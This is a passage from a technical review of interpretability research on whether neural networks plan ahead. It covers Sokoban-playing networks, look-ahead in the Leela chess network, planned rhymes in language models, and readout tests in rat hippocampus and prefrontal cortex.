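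| What the probe predicts | F1 score | Edits that changed the move as intended | Best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the player | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Which box comes next | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Which target comes next | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

Only editing along the box directions strongly affected what the network did. Editing along the probe for the next box or the probe for the player's direction had little effect, although the next-box probe predicted behaviour slightly better than the player-direction probe.

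The results of the two studies agree for boxes but differ for the player. Bush and colleagues could redirect the player on at least 90% of levels, while Taufeeque and colleagues could do so on only 7% of moves, or 21% in the best case.

### Path channels

A later study of the same network helps explain the difference. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked directly at the numbers inside the network instead of using probes. They inspected all 96 channels, 32 in each of the three layers. Each channel holds one number for every square, so it can be drawn as a map of the board.

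Many channels can be read without a decoder. In 20 channels, a square is active if a box will later move off it in one particular direction. Another 10 do the same for the player, and 29 combine several directions. Taufeeque and colleagues call these 59 the path channels. Some mostly cover the next ten moves, while others reach up to about fifty moves ahead. This separation lets the network store two plans for one square, such as a push to the right now and a push down later.

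To test whether the network needs these channels, the researchers erased what each had carried over from the previous step and let the network recompute it from the current board. This cut the number of levels solved by 57.6% when done to the path channels and by 10.5% when done to the other 37 channels. Erasing only 37 path channels, chosen at random, still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference is not just due to there being more path channels. The network could see the board throughout, so it mainly lost the plan it had built up over earlier steps.

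They then set channels to new values and checked whether the next move changed, as in the best-case test. Editing the box channels worked on 86.3% of moves, compared with 82.5% for the box probe. Editing the player channels worked on 53.2%, compared with 20.7% for the player probe. Taufeeque and colleagues conclude that the probes gave some weight to channels that merely correlate with the plan. Training favors any channel that helps a probe predict, so adding the probe's weights back into the network also disturbs channels that have no part in the plan.

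A few other channels hold only the player's next move. Editing them worked about 99% of the time, but this result is less informative than it sounds because editing these channels is close to editing the output itself.

### Why the studies differ on the player's direction

Even with the better method, changing the player channels worked only about half the time. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that these channels matter only when the player is not pushing a box, and that they did not restrict the test to such moves. This fits the levels that Bush and colleagues used, where the player had to choose a path before reaching any boxes, so they tested the player's plan when the network relies on it.

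Other differences probably contributed.

- On the hand-built levels, both routes led to a solution. On the hard levels, many of the alternative moves would have been bad ones.
- Bush and colleagues marked the whole short path as "never" at every step. Taufeeque and colleagues edited one square and left the rest of the old plan in place.
- The two probes put the same step on different squares. If the player is about to move from square A to square B, Bush and colleagues' concept records the step on B, as the direction of arrival. Taufeeque and colleagues' concept records it on A, as the direction of departure. The first kind of edit can act on squares ahead of the player while the route is still forming, and the second acts only when the player is about to leave.
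- As the random vectors showed, some of Bush and colleagues' successes with the player's path may not have depended on the meaning of the vector at all.

The studies differed in all these ways at once, so we can't tell how much each difference mattered. A simple way to check the main explanation would be to repeat the single-move test only on moves where the player pushes nothing.

### What happens when the edit stops

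In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found that they could lock the network into one of two equally good plans. But when they imposed a worse plan and then stopped intervening, the network usually formed a better one and followed that instead.

This doesn't necessarily show that the imposed plan had little influence. A program that kept following a bad plan after the intervention ended would be using the plan without evaluating it, and Bush and colleagues define planning to include evaluation. Taufeeque and colleagues also suggest a more mundane explanation: they edited only the current square, so the activity on other squares still contradicted the new plan.

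The path channels show how the old plan could return. The network starts short stretches of path at the boxes and targets, then extends them one square at a time, usually straight ahead. When a stretch runs into a wall, the wall produces negative activity that spreads back along the stretch and erases it. When two stretches point in different directions from the same square, they suppress each other and the stronger one survives.

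Taufeeque and colleagues tested the erasing step by making the negative activity positive. In one example, the decoded plan then ran through a wall. In a larger test on 512 levels, the change prevented erasure 85% of the time in the long-range channels and 49% in the short-range ones.

All these processes continue while an experimenter edits a square. While the edit lasts, it can override the competing route at that square, but the network keeps generating that route from the boxes and targets on the board. Once the edit stops, the competing route can replace the edited one.

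If this is right, an imposed plan should last longer when it is more complete. Taufeeque and colleagues describe a level that fits this prediction, in which a box could reach its target by a route of 7 squares or one of 13. They wrote both routes into the network's starting memory, each two squares short of completion, and let it run. The network completed both, kept the long route and dropped the short one. When they left the long route three squares short, the network kept the short one. So the network seems to select whichever route connects first. It normally selects short routes because they take less time to build, and it has no separate measure of length that would make it reject a long route already in place.

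This result comes from one specially designed level, but some of Bush and colleagues' examples support the same conclusion. When they removed a wall partway through a level to open a shorter route, the decoded plan switched to the new route in three of five examples and stayed the same in the other two. When they added a wall that blocked the planned route, the network could find a way round. An obstacle produces negative activity that erases the old plan, whereas a plan for a new shortcut has to compete with the old one.

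In 2024, Taufeeque and colleagues found no sign that the network held several plans at once and chose between them, and they concluded with low confidence that it did not. The 2025 results change that conclusion, because they show two routes active together in the path channels until one suppresses the other. This is a limited comparison, since the route with the stronger activity prevails, and it may not be the one with the better outcome.

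Taufeeque and colleagues trained four more DRC networks from different random starting points, and the same path channels and suppression appeared in all four. Both groups also report evidence of plans in a Sokoban-playing ResNet, a more common type of network. Sokoban may be unusually well suited to this research, though, because each part of a plan belongs to a particular square, so researchers know where to look for it.

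### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess has the same advantage, but the game is harder and the network is much larger. Leela Chess Zero, a leading chess engine, normally combines a neural network with a search program that tries out sequences of moves. In *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*, Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied the network without the search program. The network is a transformer with 15 layers and one list of activations per square at each layer. It takes in the board and gives a probability for every legal move in a single pass, so any looking ahead has to happen within that pass.

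Jenner and colleagues collected 22,500 puzzles that have one winning line of play and that Leela solved but a weaker network did not. In one, White sacrifices a knight on g6, a pawn captures it, and a white rook moves to h4 for checkmate on the third move, counting both sides' moves. If Leela finds the sacrifice by looking ahead, its activity at h4 should affect its choice before any piece has moved.

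They tested this with activation patching. For each puzzle, they made a small change to the board, such as removing a piece, that altered Leela's top move but had little effect on the weaker network's output. They then ran Leela on the original board and replaced its activations with those from the altered board, one square and one layer at a time. They measured the effect in log odds, ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is Leela's probability for the correct first move.

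At layer 10, patching the square where the third move would end lowered the log odds by 1.88 on average, enough to reduce a probability of 50% to 13%. To make the comparison strict, Jenner and colleagues took the largest effect in each puzzle among all squares except the altered one and the destinations of the first and third moves. These largest effects averaged only 0.55.

One attention head in layer 12 of Leela (a component that moves information between squares) often passes information from the third move's destination to the first move's destination. Its attention pattern has 4,096 entries, one for each pair of squares. Setting the entry for this pair to zero lowered the log odds by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles, a much larger effect than zeroing the other 4,095 entries together. A probe identified the third move's destination with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe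 on an untrained copy of the network.

These tests of necessity show that Leela's confidence in the right move depends on information at a square that matters two moves later. They do not show that installing a different future move would make Leela play the first move of a different line, as sending the Sokoban player the long way round would require. The puzzles also favour look-ahead, because Jenner and colleagues chose positions that are hard to judge at a glance. The effects were stronger when the opponent replied by moving to the first move's destination, usually to capture a sacrificed piece.

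Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, came closer to testing the plan's content. Cruz selected 609 puzzles with two good lines between which Leela was roughly evenly split. Patching the square of one line's third move often made Leela more likely to play the other line's first move. This would be expected if Leela weighs the two lines against each other, whereas general damage would not be expected to favour the unpatched line. The effects were smaller than in puzzles with a single line.

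Cruz also found effects from the fifth move and weak signs of the seventh. Probes found information about the opponent's moves, but patching the squares of those moves had no significant direct effect when they were distinct from the player's squares. Leela may use that information in a way that patching one square doesn't reveal, or may not use it at all. Cruz cautions that the experiments cannot distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching.

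### A plan that works but loses

A network can also use a correct plan and still play a different move. Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025), in *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, converted the activations at each of Leela's layers into move probabilities, as if the network had stopped there. In many puzzles, the right move had the highest probability at an intermediate layer but not at the final one. They collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles, some with checkmate only a couple of moves away.

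Sandmann and colleagues repeated the earlier tests in these positions and found that the look-ahead was still present. Patching the third move's destination still had an unusually large effect. Zeroing the same single attention entry still lowered the log odds of the correct move by more than 1.5 in over 10% of puzzles. In one example, the probability of the correct move fell from 5.8% to 1.0%. Leela would not have played that move even without the change, so an experimenter who recorded only the chosen move would have seen no effect.

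The correct moves were mostly forcing ones such as checks and captures, and 87% of the puzzles involved a sacrifice. Leela usually played a quiet move instead. Sandmann and colleagues suspected that the network's last layers favour cautious play, which is sensible in most games but wrong in these positions. To test this, they steered the network's activity at layer 13 so that it put less weight on reducing the opponent's threats. Leela then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles.

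This is good evidence that a preference for caution helps to override the plan, but the steering probably did more than weaken that preference. In a general set of 10,000 puzzles, it also enabled Leela to solve about a third of those it had not solved at any layer, where there was no earlier solution to recover. With steering, Leela solved 519 puzzles that it had previously failed, and failed 129 that it had previously solved.

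The fraction λ, introduced earlier, describes how often an action follows the plan rather than something else, but in Leela the plan and other influences seem to combine within a single decision. The look-ahead raises the probability of the winning move, while other parts of the network lower it. In a forgotten puzzle, those other parts have the larger effect.

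## Do language models use the rhymes that can be decoded in advance?

Unlike Sokoban and chess, text has no board that researchers can use to locate a plan. Rhyming couplets partly make up for this. The two lines have to end in rhyming words, so researchers know roughly what a plan for the second line would contain and when the model would carry it out. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme comes about eight tokens after the line break on average.

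A language model writes one token at a time and could rhyme the second line of a couplet with the first in two ways. It could improvise, writing most of the line without regard to its ending and finding a rhyming word only when it reaches the end. Or it could plan, choosing the rhyming word before it starts the line and then writing words that lead up to it.

A model must use the last word of the first line whether it plans the rhyme in advance or looks back for the sound at the last moment. In either case, replacing the activity at "fright" with activity from "fear" should make the second line end in a word like "appear". Evidence for planning therefore has to come from activity that represents the coming word, or from changes in the second line before the rhyme.

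Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, set two conditions for planning. Forward planning requires an internal representation that causes the model to write a particular word or concept at least two tokens later. Backward planning requires the same representation to cause the model to write words that prepare for that word or concept. In the sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin", for example, a representation of Austin may already be active at the word "Texas", and removing it may stop the model from writing "Austin". But the model would have written "is" even without that representation, so this would be forward planning without backward planning.

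### "Rabbit" and "habit" in Claude 3.5 Haiku

The best-known evidence for planned rhymes comes from Anthropic's paper *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025). The researchers gave the company's Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model from 2024, the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". The model's most likely second line was "His hunger was like a starving rabbit".

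To find out how the model arrived at "rabbit", the researchers trained a cross-layer transcoder, a second network that approximates part of the model's computation using 30 million features. Only a few features are active at a time, and each tends to respond to one recognisable thing, such as a word, a sound or a topic. This makes features easier to interpret than raw activations, although the approximation is imperfect.

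Lindsey and colleagues, who had expected the model to improvise, traced the computation back from "rabbit" and found that features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Features for the sound at the end of "grab it" had activated them.

They then changed these features in the model. In one test, working at one token at a time, they suppressed "rabbit" and "habit" and injected "green", a feature from another poem. This changed the probability of the final word only when they did it at the line break. Suppressing "rabbit" also changed the words leading up to the ending. The original line used a comparison ("like a"), which suits a rabbit but not a habit. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) gives "His hunger was a powerful habit" as an example of the altered line.

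Lindsey and colleagues also injected "rabbit" or "green" in a random sample of 25 poems, and the model ended its line with the injected word in 70% of cases. After a first line about moonlight that ended in "light", injecting "green" produced "Upon the meadow's verdant green".

This is good evidence of sufficiency. The injected word appeared several tokens after the intervention, at the end of a sentence that led up to it, even though it did not rhyme. General damage to the model would be very unlikely to do that. Similarly, in Sokoban, when Bush and colleagues changed a few entries in a network's plan, the network filled in the rest of the route.

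It is less clear how often the model plans this way. Lindsey and colleagues found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they investigated. The transcoder may have missed the features in the other half, or the model may not always plan. Lindsey and colleagues' evidence that the line break is important comes from a single poem. One of the lines they list as a success for "rabbit" ends in "timid hare", so the injected feature may sometimes have conveyed the animal rather than the exact word.

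### Rhymes that are decodable but have no effect

Outside researchers cannot inspect the activations of Claude 3.5 Haiku, so they have turned to open models, whose weights anyone can download. The studies below use models from Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. The number followed by "B" in a model's name is its size in billions of parameters, the weights that training adjusts.

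Ma and Rui compared a probe at the line break with one at the first token of the second line. The two should have done equally well if the line break held no special information about the rhyme. The probe at the line break did better, and its advantage grew with model size. In Gemma-3, the largest gap in accuracy rose from 0.11 at 1B to 0.38 at 27B. The gap was indistinguishable from zero in the smaller Qwen3 and Llama-3 models but clearly positive in Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B. As a check, they trained similar probes on ordinary text, and at eight tokens ahead these did no better than guessing from word frequencies.

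To test whether the models use this information, Ma and Rui gave them pairs of prompts, each containing the first line of a couplet and the first few words of the second. The prompts in a pair differed only in the last word of the first line, such as "fright" and "fear". Ma and Rui replaced the activity at one token with activity from the other prompt, then let the model finish the couplet. In one example, activity from the "fear" prompt led the model to continue "and hoped that" with "someone would appear".

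In Gemma-3-27B, replacing the activity at the last word worked well for redirecting the rhyme in the early layers but stopped working around layer 30, at about the same depth where replacing the activity at the line break began to work. At layer 33, replacing the line break activity redirected 63% of lines to the new rhyme (95% confidence interval 48% to 78%). The information that determines the rhyme therefore seems to move from the last word to the line break partway through the network, mostly through five attention heads. In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, replacing the activity at the line break had almost no effect at any layer.

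Ma and Rui also replaced a token's activity in every layer at once. The table gives the percentage of lines that then ended in the new rhyme.

| Model | Activity replaced at the last word of line one | Activity replaced at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 90% | 0% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85% | 67% |
| Qwen3-14B | 63% | 7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 76% | 1% |
| Llama-3 8B | 79% | 0% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 75% | 2% |

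In Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.1-70B, activity at the line break predicts the rhyme but has almost no effect on it, as with Z in the earlier cue example.

Ma and Rui used two controls to test whether any large disturbance at the last word could have produced the new rhymes. They replaced the activity there with zeros or with activity from an unrelated sentence about the weather. Both controls produced the new rhyme rarely, if at all, in Gemma-3-27B and Qwen3-32B. Replacing the outputs of random sets of attention heads at the line break in Gemma-3-27B had no effect.

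The result for Gemma-3-27B comes from only five pairs of prompts, and the rate at layer 33 ranged from 40% to 90% between pairs. Steering gave a similar result with much more data. Ma and Rui added the average difference in activity between two rhyme sounds to the activity at the line break. When they did this in layers 30 to 40, Gemma-3-27B used the new rhyme in 85% to 95% of its lines. Steering had little effect on the other two large models.

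Still, the information that moves to the line break could be either a chosen word, such as "appear", or just a copy of the sound that the rhyme has to match. A model that copied the sound to the line break and used it only at the end of the next line would pass these tests without planning anything. Ma and Rui also acknowledge that the activity might influence the rhyme only when an experimenter inserts it.

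Hanna and Ameisen found a similar gap between decoding and use outside poetry. They asked models to continue a story with a sentence that introduced a new animal, and trained probes to predict which of four common animals it would be. The probes did fairly well in some models, with F1 scores of about 0.6 to 0.7 out of 1 in Llama-3 8B. But when Hanna and Ameisen replaced all the activity at the last token of the prompt with activity from a prompt that had led to a different animal, the model wrote that other animal less than 10% of the time.

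### Small models and the token before the rhyme

Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tried to reproduce the Claude 3.5 Haiku results in four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using six publicly available transcoders. Lindsey and colleagues had found their features by tracing back from a completed rhyme. Jacopin had no tools to do this with the open transcoders and instead looked for features that directly promote particular words, a choice that strongly affected the results.

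In the first experiment, Jacopin gave each model a four-line poem that stopped just before its last word, then suppressed features for the expected rhyme and injected a feature for another word, repeating this at every token. In Gemma 2 2B, injecting "around" at the final token of the prompt raised that word's probability from about 0.00000005 to 0.48. In Llama 3.2 1B, the probability of "that" reached 0.85. In the Qwen3 models, the injected word's probability never reached 0.01. The same intervention at the line breaks had no effect in any model.

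A broader analysis covered 444 combinations of poem and injected word in Gemma and Llama. In all 247 that had a detectable effect, the effect was greatest at the final token, next to the rhyme. This resembles the result in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where only one location was effective, but that location was the line break several words earlier.

Jacopin's random controls show that the location of the peak is not evidence of where the model selects its rhyme. In three combinations of model and transcoder, Jacopin injected ten randomly chosen features and ten random directions of matching size. The random features also tended to have their greatest effect at the final token, where each one promoted its own top word. This happened with all ten in Gemma, nine in Llama and six in Qwen3. Activity at the final token feeds straight into the next word, so almost anything injected there has more influence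 than it would earlier.

The size of the effect depended on the feature. No random feature raised the probability of the word it promoted most above 0.3%, whereas the chosen features raised "around" to 48% and "that" to 85%. None of the random features or directions raised the probability of the target word above 0.007%. The chosen features therefore specify particular words, but this is evidence about how the model outputs a word, not about whether it planned one. Word output alone would not explain the result in Claude 3.5 Haiku, where the intervention worked at a token well before the rhyme.

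A poem that stops just before the rhyme leaves the model nothing to plan, so Jacopin also had the models write the whole last line, with the injection at the line break before it. In Gemma 2 2B, "around" became the first word of the line in 703 of 720 samples, compared with none without the injection. But the injection had no clear effect on the last word. The line typically still ended in the poem's original rhyme sound, as in "Around the beach he soon found out".

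With steering, the number of endings that rhymed with "around" rose from 21 to 38 of 720, but these counts include lines that simply repeated "around" at the end. Without those lines, the counts were 17 and 23, a difference well within chance. Jacopin also reports stricter counts, in which steering appears to reduce the number of new rhymes. These exclude any line that contains "around" before its last word, which removes nearly all the steered lines, so the count would fall almost regardless of how steering affected rhyming.

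The most informative experiment did not use features. Jacopin took pairs of poems that were identical up to the last word of the third line, which set a different rhyme in each. In Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin replaced all of the activity at the next line break, in every layer, with activity from the other poem. After the replacement, 11 of 1,260 lines took the other poem's rhyme, compared with 4 of 1,260 without it (p = 0.12). The experiment was large enough to detect a shift of about 1.4%. The activity at the line break differed between the two poems, so it contained some information about the preceding word, but that information had no measurable effect on the rhyme.

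This is hard to reconcile with a plan at the line break in Gemma 2 2B. Without any intervention, the model used its own poem's rhyme in 357 of the 1,260 lines, or 28%. If activity at the line break had determined those rhymes, replacing it should have redirected hundreds of lines. Replacing the activity at the last word of the third line would have been a useful positive control for whether the method can change a rhyme in this model.

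Jacopin presents these results as a limit on how far the findings on Claude 3.5 Haiku generalize, not a refutation of them. Jacopin estimates that Claude 3.5 Haiku is 100 to 1,000 times larger than the models tested here. Choosing features because they promote a word could easily miss a plan represented more abstractly. The last experiment avoids that problem, but Jacopin could run it only in Gemma 2 2B, because Llama 3.2 1B rarely rhymed on the poems it required. The number of poems was also small, because models of this size rhyme reliably only under narrow conditions.

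### Removing one word and installing another

*What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (Jacopin, 2026), an earlier study of two of the same models, shows why an experimenter's definition of success matters. In the paper, "prolepsis" means that a model commits to an answer early and no later layer corrects it. The first version described the final token of the prompt as the planning site. A revision in July 2026 corrected this, noting that the line break, where Anthropic had found its effect, does nothing in these models.

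In one test on Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin replaced activity in the model with activity from a prompt that would naturally lead to a different rhyme. The original word's score fell by 9.72. These scores are logits, the inputs to softmax, so the drop made the word about e^9.72, or 17,000, times less likely relative to any word whose score stayed the same.

But the intended word never became the model's first choice. Its score started about 25 below the original word's. If the replacement didn't change the intended word's score, the gap shrank only to about 15, which still left the original word millions of times more likely.

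Measuring only the loss of the original word would have shown a huge effect. That loss shows that the replaced activity contributed to the word, which is evidence of necessity, but it doesn't show that the new activity contained a usable plan for the other rhyme. To show that, the model has to write the other rhyme, as Gemma-3-27B did when Ma and Rui replaced the activity at its line break.

Jacopin needed a different method to install a word. Pushing against features for the "-out" rhyme while injecting the feature for "around" raised the probability of "around" to 0.457. Jacopin's first explanation was that the experimenter has to suppress the natural rhyme before another can replace it. The later stress test makes this doubtful, because the supposedly suppressed features were already inactive at that token. Pushing them below zero therefore amounted to a second injection, in the opposite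 direction to "-out" words.

### Do the words before the rhyme change?

If a model writes a line towards a planned ending, changing the plan should also change the words before that ending. Hanna and Ameisen tested this in Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They looked for features that represent the sound of a rhyme at the end of the first line. They multiplied the original sound's features by −3 and added the features of another sound at seven times their usual strength.

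The 8B and 14B models then produced the new rhyme about 40% of the time, a moderate success rate given that the models rhyme at most about 60% of the time without steering. Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen counted how many tokens the steered and original lines shared before they diverged. In the larger models, steered lines diverged sooner than lines that differed only because of random sampling.

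The changed words may not lead to the new rhyme, however. To test this, Hanna and Ameisen removed the last word from the original and steered lines and asked the model to complete each one while steering it towards the new rhyme. If the steered words led to the new rhyme, the model should have produced it more often after them than after the original words, but it produced it about equally often after both. With the steering turned off, the model completed the steered lines with the original rhyme nearly 60% of the time.

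Hanna and Ameisen conclude that these models plan rhymes forward but show little backward planning. In most of the couplets they examined, the larger models seemed to write the second line with little planning and retrieve the rhyme sound from the earlier text near the end. Sometimes, though, a feature for "night" was already active before the model wrote "in the night", which suggests that it had planned a few words ahead.

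Planning one word ahead is easier to demonstrate than planning a rhyme. Given "Someone who handles financial records is", a model has to write "an" if the next word will be "accountant". Qwen3-14B usually got this right, and removing its features for the planned noun made "an" less likely. Strengthening such features helped smaller models that had chosen "a" by mistake, but strengthening randomly chosen features did not. Hanna and Ameisen report these random controls for grammatical tasks like this one but not for couplets.

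Maar and colleagues reached a more positive conclusion about rhymes, in 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. They used ten rhyme families, such as words ending in "-ight" or "-ing", with 85 example lines for each. To steer from family A to family B, they added

v = 1.5 × (mean activity for B − mean activity for A)

to the activity at a single token. At the last word of the first line, this worked in every model, usually about as often as the model rhymed without steering. In one example, "Soaring above where true joy will sing" became "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

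To test whether the earlier words had prepared for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then asked the model for a new ending. Only the remaining words could indicate the original rhyme. In all 23 models, the new ending belonged to the original rhyme family more often than expected by chance. When the line had been written under steering, the new ending matched at a similar rate the rhyme family that the steering targeted.

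The two tests measure different things, which may explain much of the disagreement. Hanna and Ameisen kept the first line and continued to steer, so the model had a strong source of information about the rhyme besides the words of the second line. Their test could therefore have missed a modest contribution from those words. Maar and colleagues removed that other source, so their test is more sensitive to such a contribution.

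The test is also easier to pass without a long-range plan. If a model looks up the rhyme two or three words before the end and writes "in a golden", the ending "light" will be likely even with the first line missing. The topic may also help, because lines that end in "night" or "light" are often about darkness and light, and words on that theme make another "-ight" ending more likely. The average difference between rhyme families could include some of this theme as well as the sound.

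Maar and colleagues also tried to steer the models towards a single word instead of a whole rhyme family. With "night" and "light", this changed the probability of the chosen word by at most 20 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B and 50 in Gemma-3-27B, smaller effects than for rhyme families. These models may mostly represent the required sound, whereas Lindsey and colleagues found that Claude 3.5 Haiku commits to a specific word.

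### Site, method and scale

Some of the apparent disagreement arises because the studies intervened in different places. Hanna and Ameisen steered Qwen3 at the end of the first line. Ma and Rui also changed the rhyme in Qwen3 by intervening at the last word of that line, and failed only at the line break. Maar and colleagues found the same pattern across more models. Intervening at the last word worked in all 23, while intervening at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma-3-27B. A positive result at the last word is therefore compatible with a negative one at the line break, and by itself is only weak evidence of planning.

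Even Gemma-3-27B can draw on the last word as well as the line break to prepare a rhyme. When Maar and colleagues prevented later tokens from drawing on either one alone, the model still rhymed and prepared for the rhyme fairly well. It failed only when they blocked both. An experimenter who blocked only the line break might have wrongly concluded that the model does not use it.

The effect of injecting a feature also depends on its type. When Jacopin injected "around" at the line break, the model wrote the word immediately. When Lindsey and colleagues injected "green", the model wrote a sentence that ended in "green". Both features represent a single word, but the first works as an instruction for the next word and the second as a plan. Sokoban-playing networks similarly have separate channels for the next move and for moves much further ahead. Searching for features by the words they promote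 tends to find those that affect the next word.

Results can also depend heavily on researchers' choices. In Jacopin's experiments, the best steering strength ranged from 1 to 25. Replacing one injected feature with another in the same small Qwen3 model changed the largest increase in probability from 3.5-fold to 33,860-fold. When Jacopin repeated Maar and colleagues' method, the vector's length varied from 4.0 in Llama 3.2 1B to 116.1 in Gemma 2 2B, so the same multiplier can have a much stronger effect in one model than in another.

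Model size explains part of the pattern. Within Gemma-3, interventions at the line break had no effect in the 12B model and a large effect in the 27B model. Jacopin's negative results in much smaller models fit this. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because intervening at the line break works in Gemma 2 9B and not in Qwen3-32B or Llama-3.1-70B. Tokenization can't explain the difference either. Gemma-3 treats the comma and the line break as separate tokens, whereas Qwen3 and Llama-3 combine them, but the smaller Gemma-3 models also separate them and show no effect. Ma and Rui leave open what makes Gemma-3-27B different.

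Nobody has yet run the same tests on all these models. A good comparison would replace the whole activity at both the last word and the line break, let each model write the entire second line, and then apply Maar and colleagues' deletion test to that line. It would also need larger models, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is two years old and the open models in these studies are small by the standards of late 2026. The existing results may not reveal much about how current models write a couplet.

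## How can one show that a later stage reads the plan?

An intervention can change behaviour without any later stage responding to the plan's content, as some of the random vectors in Sokoban probably did. It might disturb other information held in the same place, or spread to another part of the brain or network.

A readout test examines the supposed reader (R), the stage between the plan (Z) and the action (A). A complete test has two parts.

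- The reader responds to content: R differs between do(Z = left) and do(Z = right), in a way that fits the two plans.
- Blocking the path removes the effect: if the experimenter sets Z to left but holds R in the state it would have had under a right-hand plan, the rat turns right.

If the rat still turns left when R is held fixed, the plan must reach the action by a route that bypasses R. Researchers can do both parts of the test in an artificial network. In animals, they have managed only parts of it, such as recording from both areas, silencing the supposed reader, or cutting the connection to it.

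### Intersection information

Recordings can at least suggest which activity a later stage might be reading. In *Cracking the Neural Code for Sensory Perception*, Panzeri, Harvey and colleagues (2017) propose looking for intersection information, the part of the information in neural activity that informs the animal's choice. They developed the idea for perception, where the animal has to identify a stimulus, but it also suits plans in tasks where one arm of a maze is correct on each trial.

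The simplest measure is the probability that, on a single trial, the decoder identifies the correct answer and the animal also chooses it. If the decoded answer and the choice are unrelated, this equals the product of the two separate probabilities. Suppose a rat makes 100 choices between two arms, with these results:

| | Rat chooses the correct arm | Rat chooses the wrong arm |
|---|---|---|
| Decoded plan is the correct arm | 72 | 8 |
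| Decoded plan is the wrong arm | 2 | 18 |

Out of 100 trials, the decoded plan is correct on 80 and the rat on 74. If the two were unrelated, we would expect both to be correct on about 59 trials (0.80 × 0.74 × 100). They are both correct on 72, so the intersection information is 0.72, compared with a chance level of 0.59. The rat chooses correctly on 90% of the trials with a correct plan and on 10% of the others.

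Comparing plan and choice trial by trial is important because neural activity can carry information about both the correct answer and the choice without connecting them. In an example from Panzeri and colleagues, two neurons both fire earlier after a green light than after a blue one, so the sum of their firing times indicates the colour. A later stage that has no signal marking when the light came on cannot use the sum, only the difference between the two times, which is unrelated to the colour. An experimenter could decode both the colour and the animal's choice from these neurons, even though the choice would match the colour only by chance.

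Pica, Piasini and colleagues (2017), in *Quantifying how much sensory information in a neural code is relevant*, developed a version based on information theory. *Stimulus information guides the emergence of behavior-related signals in primary somatosensory cortex* describes how to compute such a measure by taking the smaller of two quantities: the information about the choice that the stimulus and the neural activity share, and the information about the stimulus that the choice and the neural activity share.

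None of these measures can show that a later stage reads the activity. Suppose the rat acts on a plan in its prefrontal cortex, and the hippocampus only receives an exact copy. That copy would produce the same table and the same score of 0.72.

As in the earlier cue example, an intervention could distinguish the two cases. Suppose an experimenter imposed left and right plans on the hippocampus at random. A rat that reads its hippocampus should follow the imposed plan on about 90% of trials, since plan and choice matched in 72 + 18 of the trials in the table. If the hippocampus holds only a copy of the plan, the rat's choices should match the imposed plans half the time.

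Panzeri and colleagues describe an experiment that used this logic. Mice located a pole with their whiskers. Both the rate and the timing of spikes in the part of the cortex that processes touch carried information about the pole's position and the mouse's response. When the experimenters stimulated these neurons to imitate the informative firing rates, the mice reported a pole that was not there. Adding information through the timing of the stimulation had no further effect. This suggests that the mice were using the rate and not the timing.

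Artificial patterns may rarely occur naturally, so Panzeri and colleagues recommend weighting each imposed pattern by how common it is in normal activity.

### Prefrontal activity during ripples

Nobody can yet impose a chosen replay on a rat, so researchers have looked for brain areas that might read natural replays. The leading candidate is the prefrontal cortex, which Jadhav and colleagues had suggested as the reader on the W-track.

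Shin, Tang and Jadhav (2019), in *Awake hippocampal-prefrontal replay mediates spatial learning and decision making*, recorded from the hippocampus and prefrontal cortex while six rats learned the W-track in a single day. Before correct choices, while the rats paused at the centre well, the hippocampus replayed paths to both side arms. Of the forward replays of these outbound paths, 111 traced the path the rat then took and 91 traced the other. The difference was not significant, and hippocampal replay alone did not predict the coming choice.

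The joint activity of the two areas was more informative. For each path, Shin and colleagues measured how strongly pairs of neurons, one in each area, fired together while the rat ran. They measured the same correlations during ripples and calculated how well the two sets matched. When the hippocampus replayed the path that the rat took, the joint activity matched that path better than the alternative, but neither path matched significantly better when it replayed the path not taken. For upcoming paths, this difference appeared only late in learning, once the rats were performing well.

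Shin and colleagues suggest that the hippocampus presents the possible paths and the prefrontal cortex helps select one. Such filtering could reconcile planning with the finding by Gillespie and colleagues that replay alone predicted the next choice poorly. But the rat may already have chosen an arm for reasons unrelated to replay. If its prefrontal activity reflected that choice, the activity would match a replay of the chosen arm better than a replay of the other arm, even if replay had no effect on that activity. Shin and colleagues acknowledge that testing their interpretation requires selectively disrupting the prefrontal part of the joint replay.

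The prefrontal cortex also produces sequences of its own. *Replay of Behavioral Sequences in the Medial Prefrontal Cortex during Rule Switching* (2020) reports that when rats paused on a plus-shaped maze, their prefrontal neurons replayed sequences resembling whole journeys from start to goal. *Neurons in the medial prefrontal cortex are involved in spatial tuning* (den Bakker and Kloosterman, 2025) concludes that prefrontal neurons signal the upcoming choice independently of ripples, although reviewers for the journal eLife were unconvinced by part of the evidence. Prefrontal activity that predicts a choice therefore need not come from hippocampal replay.

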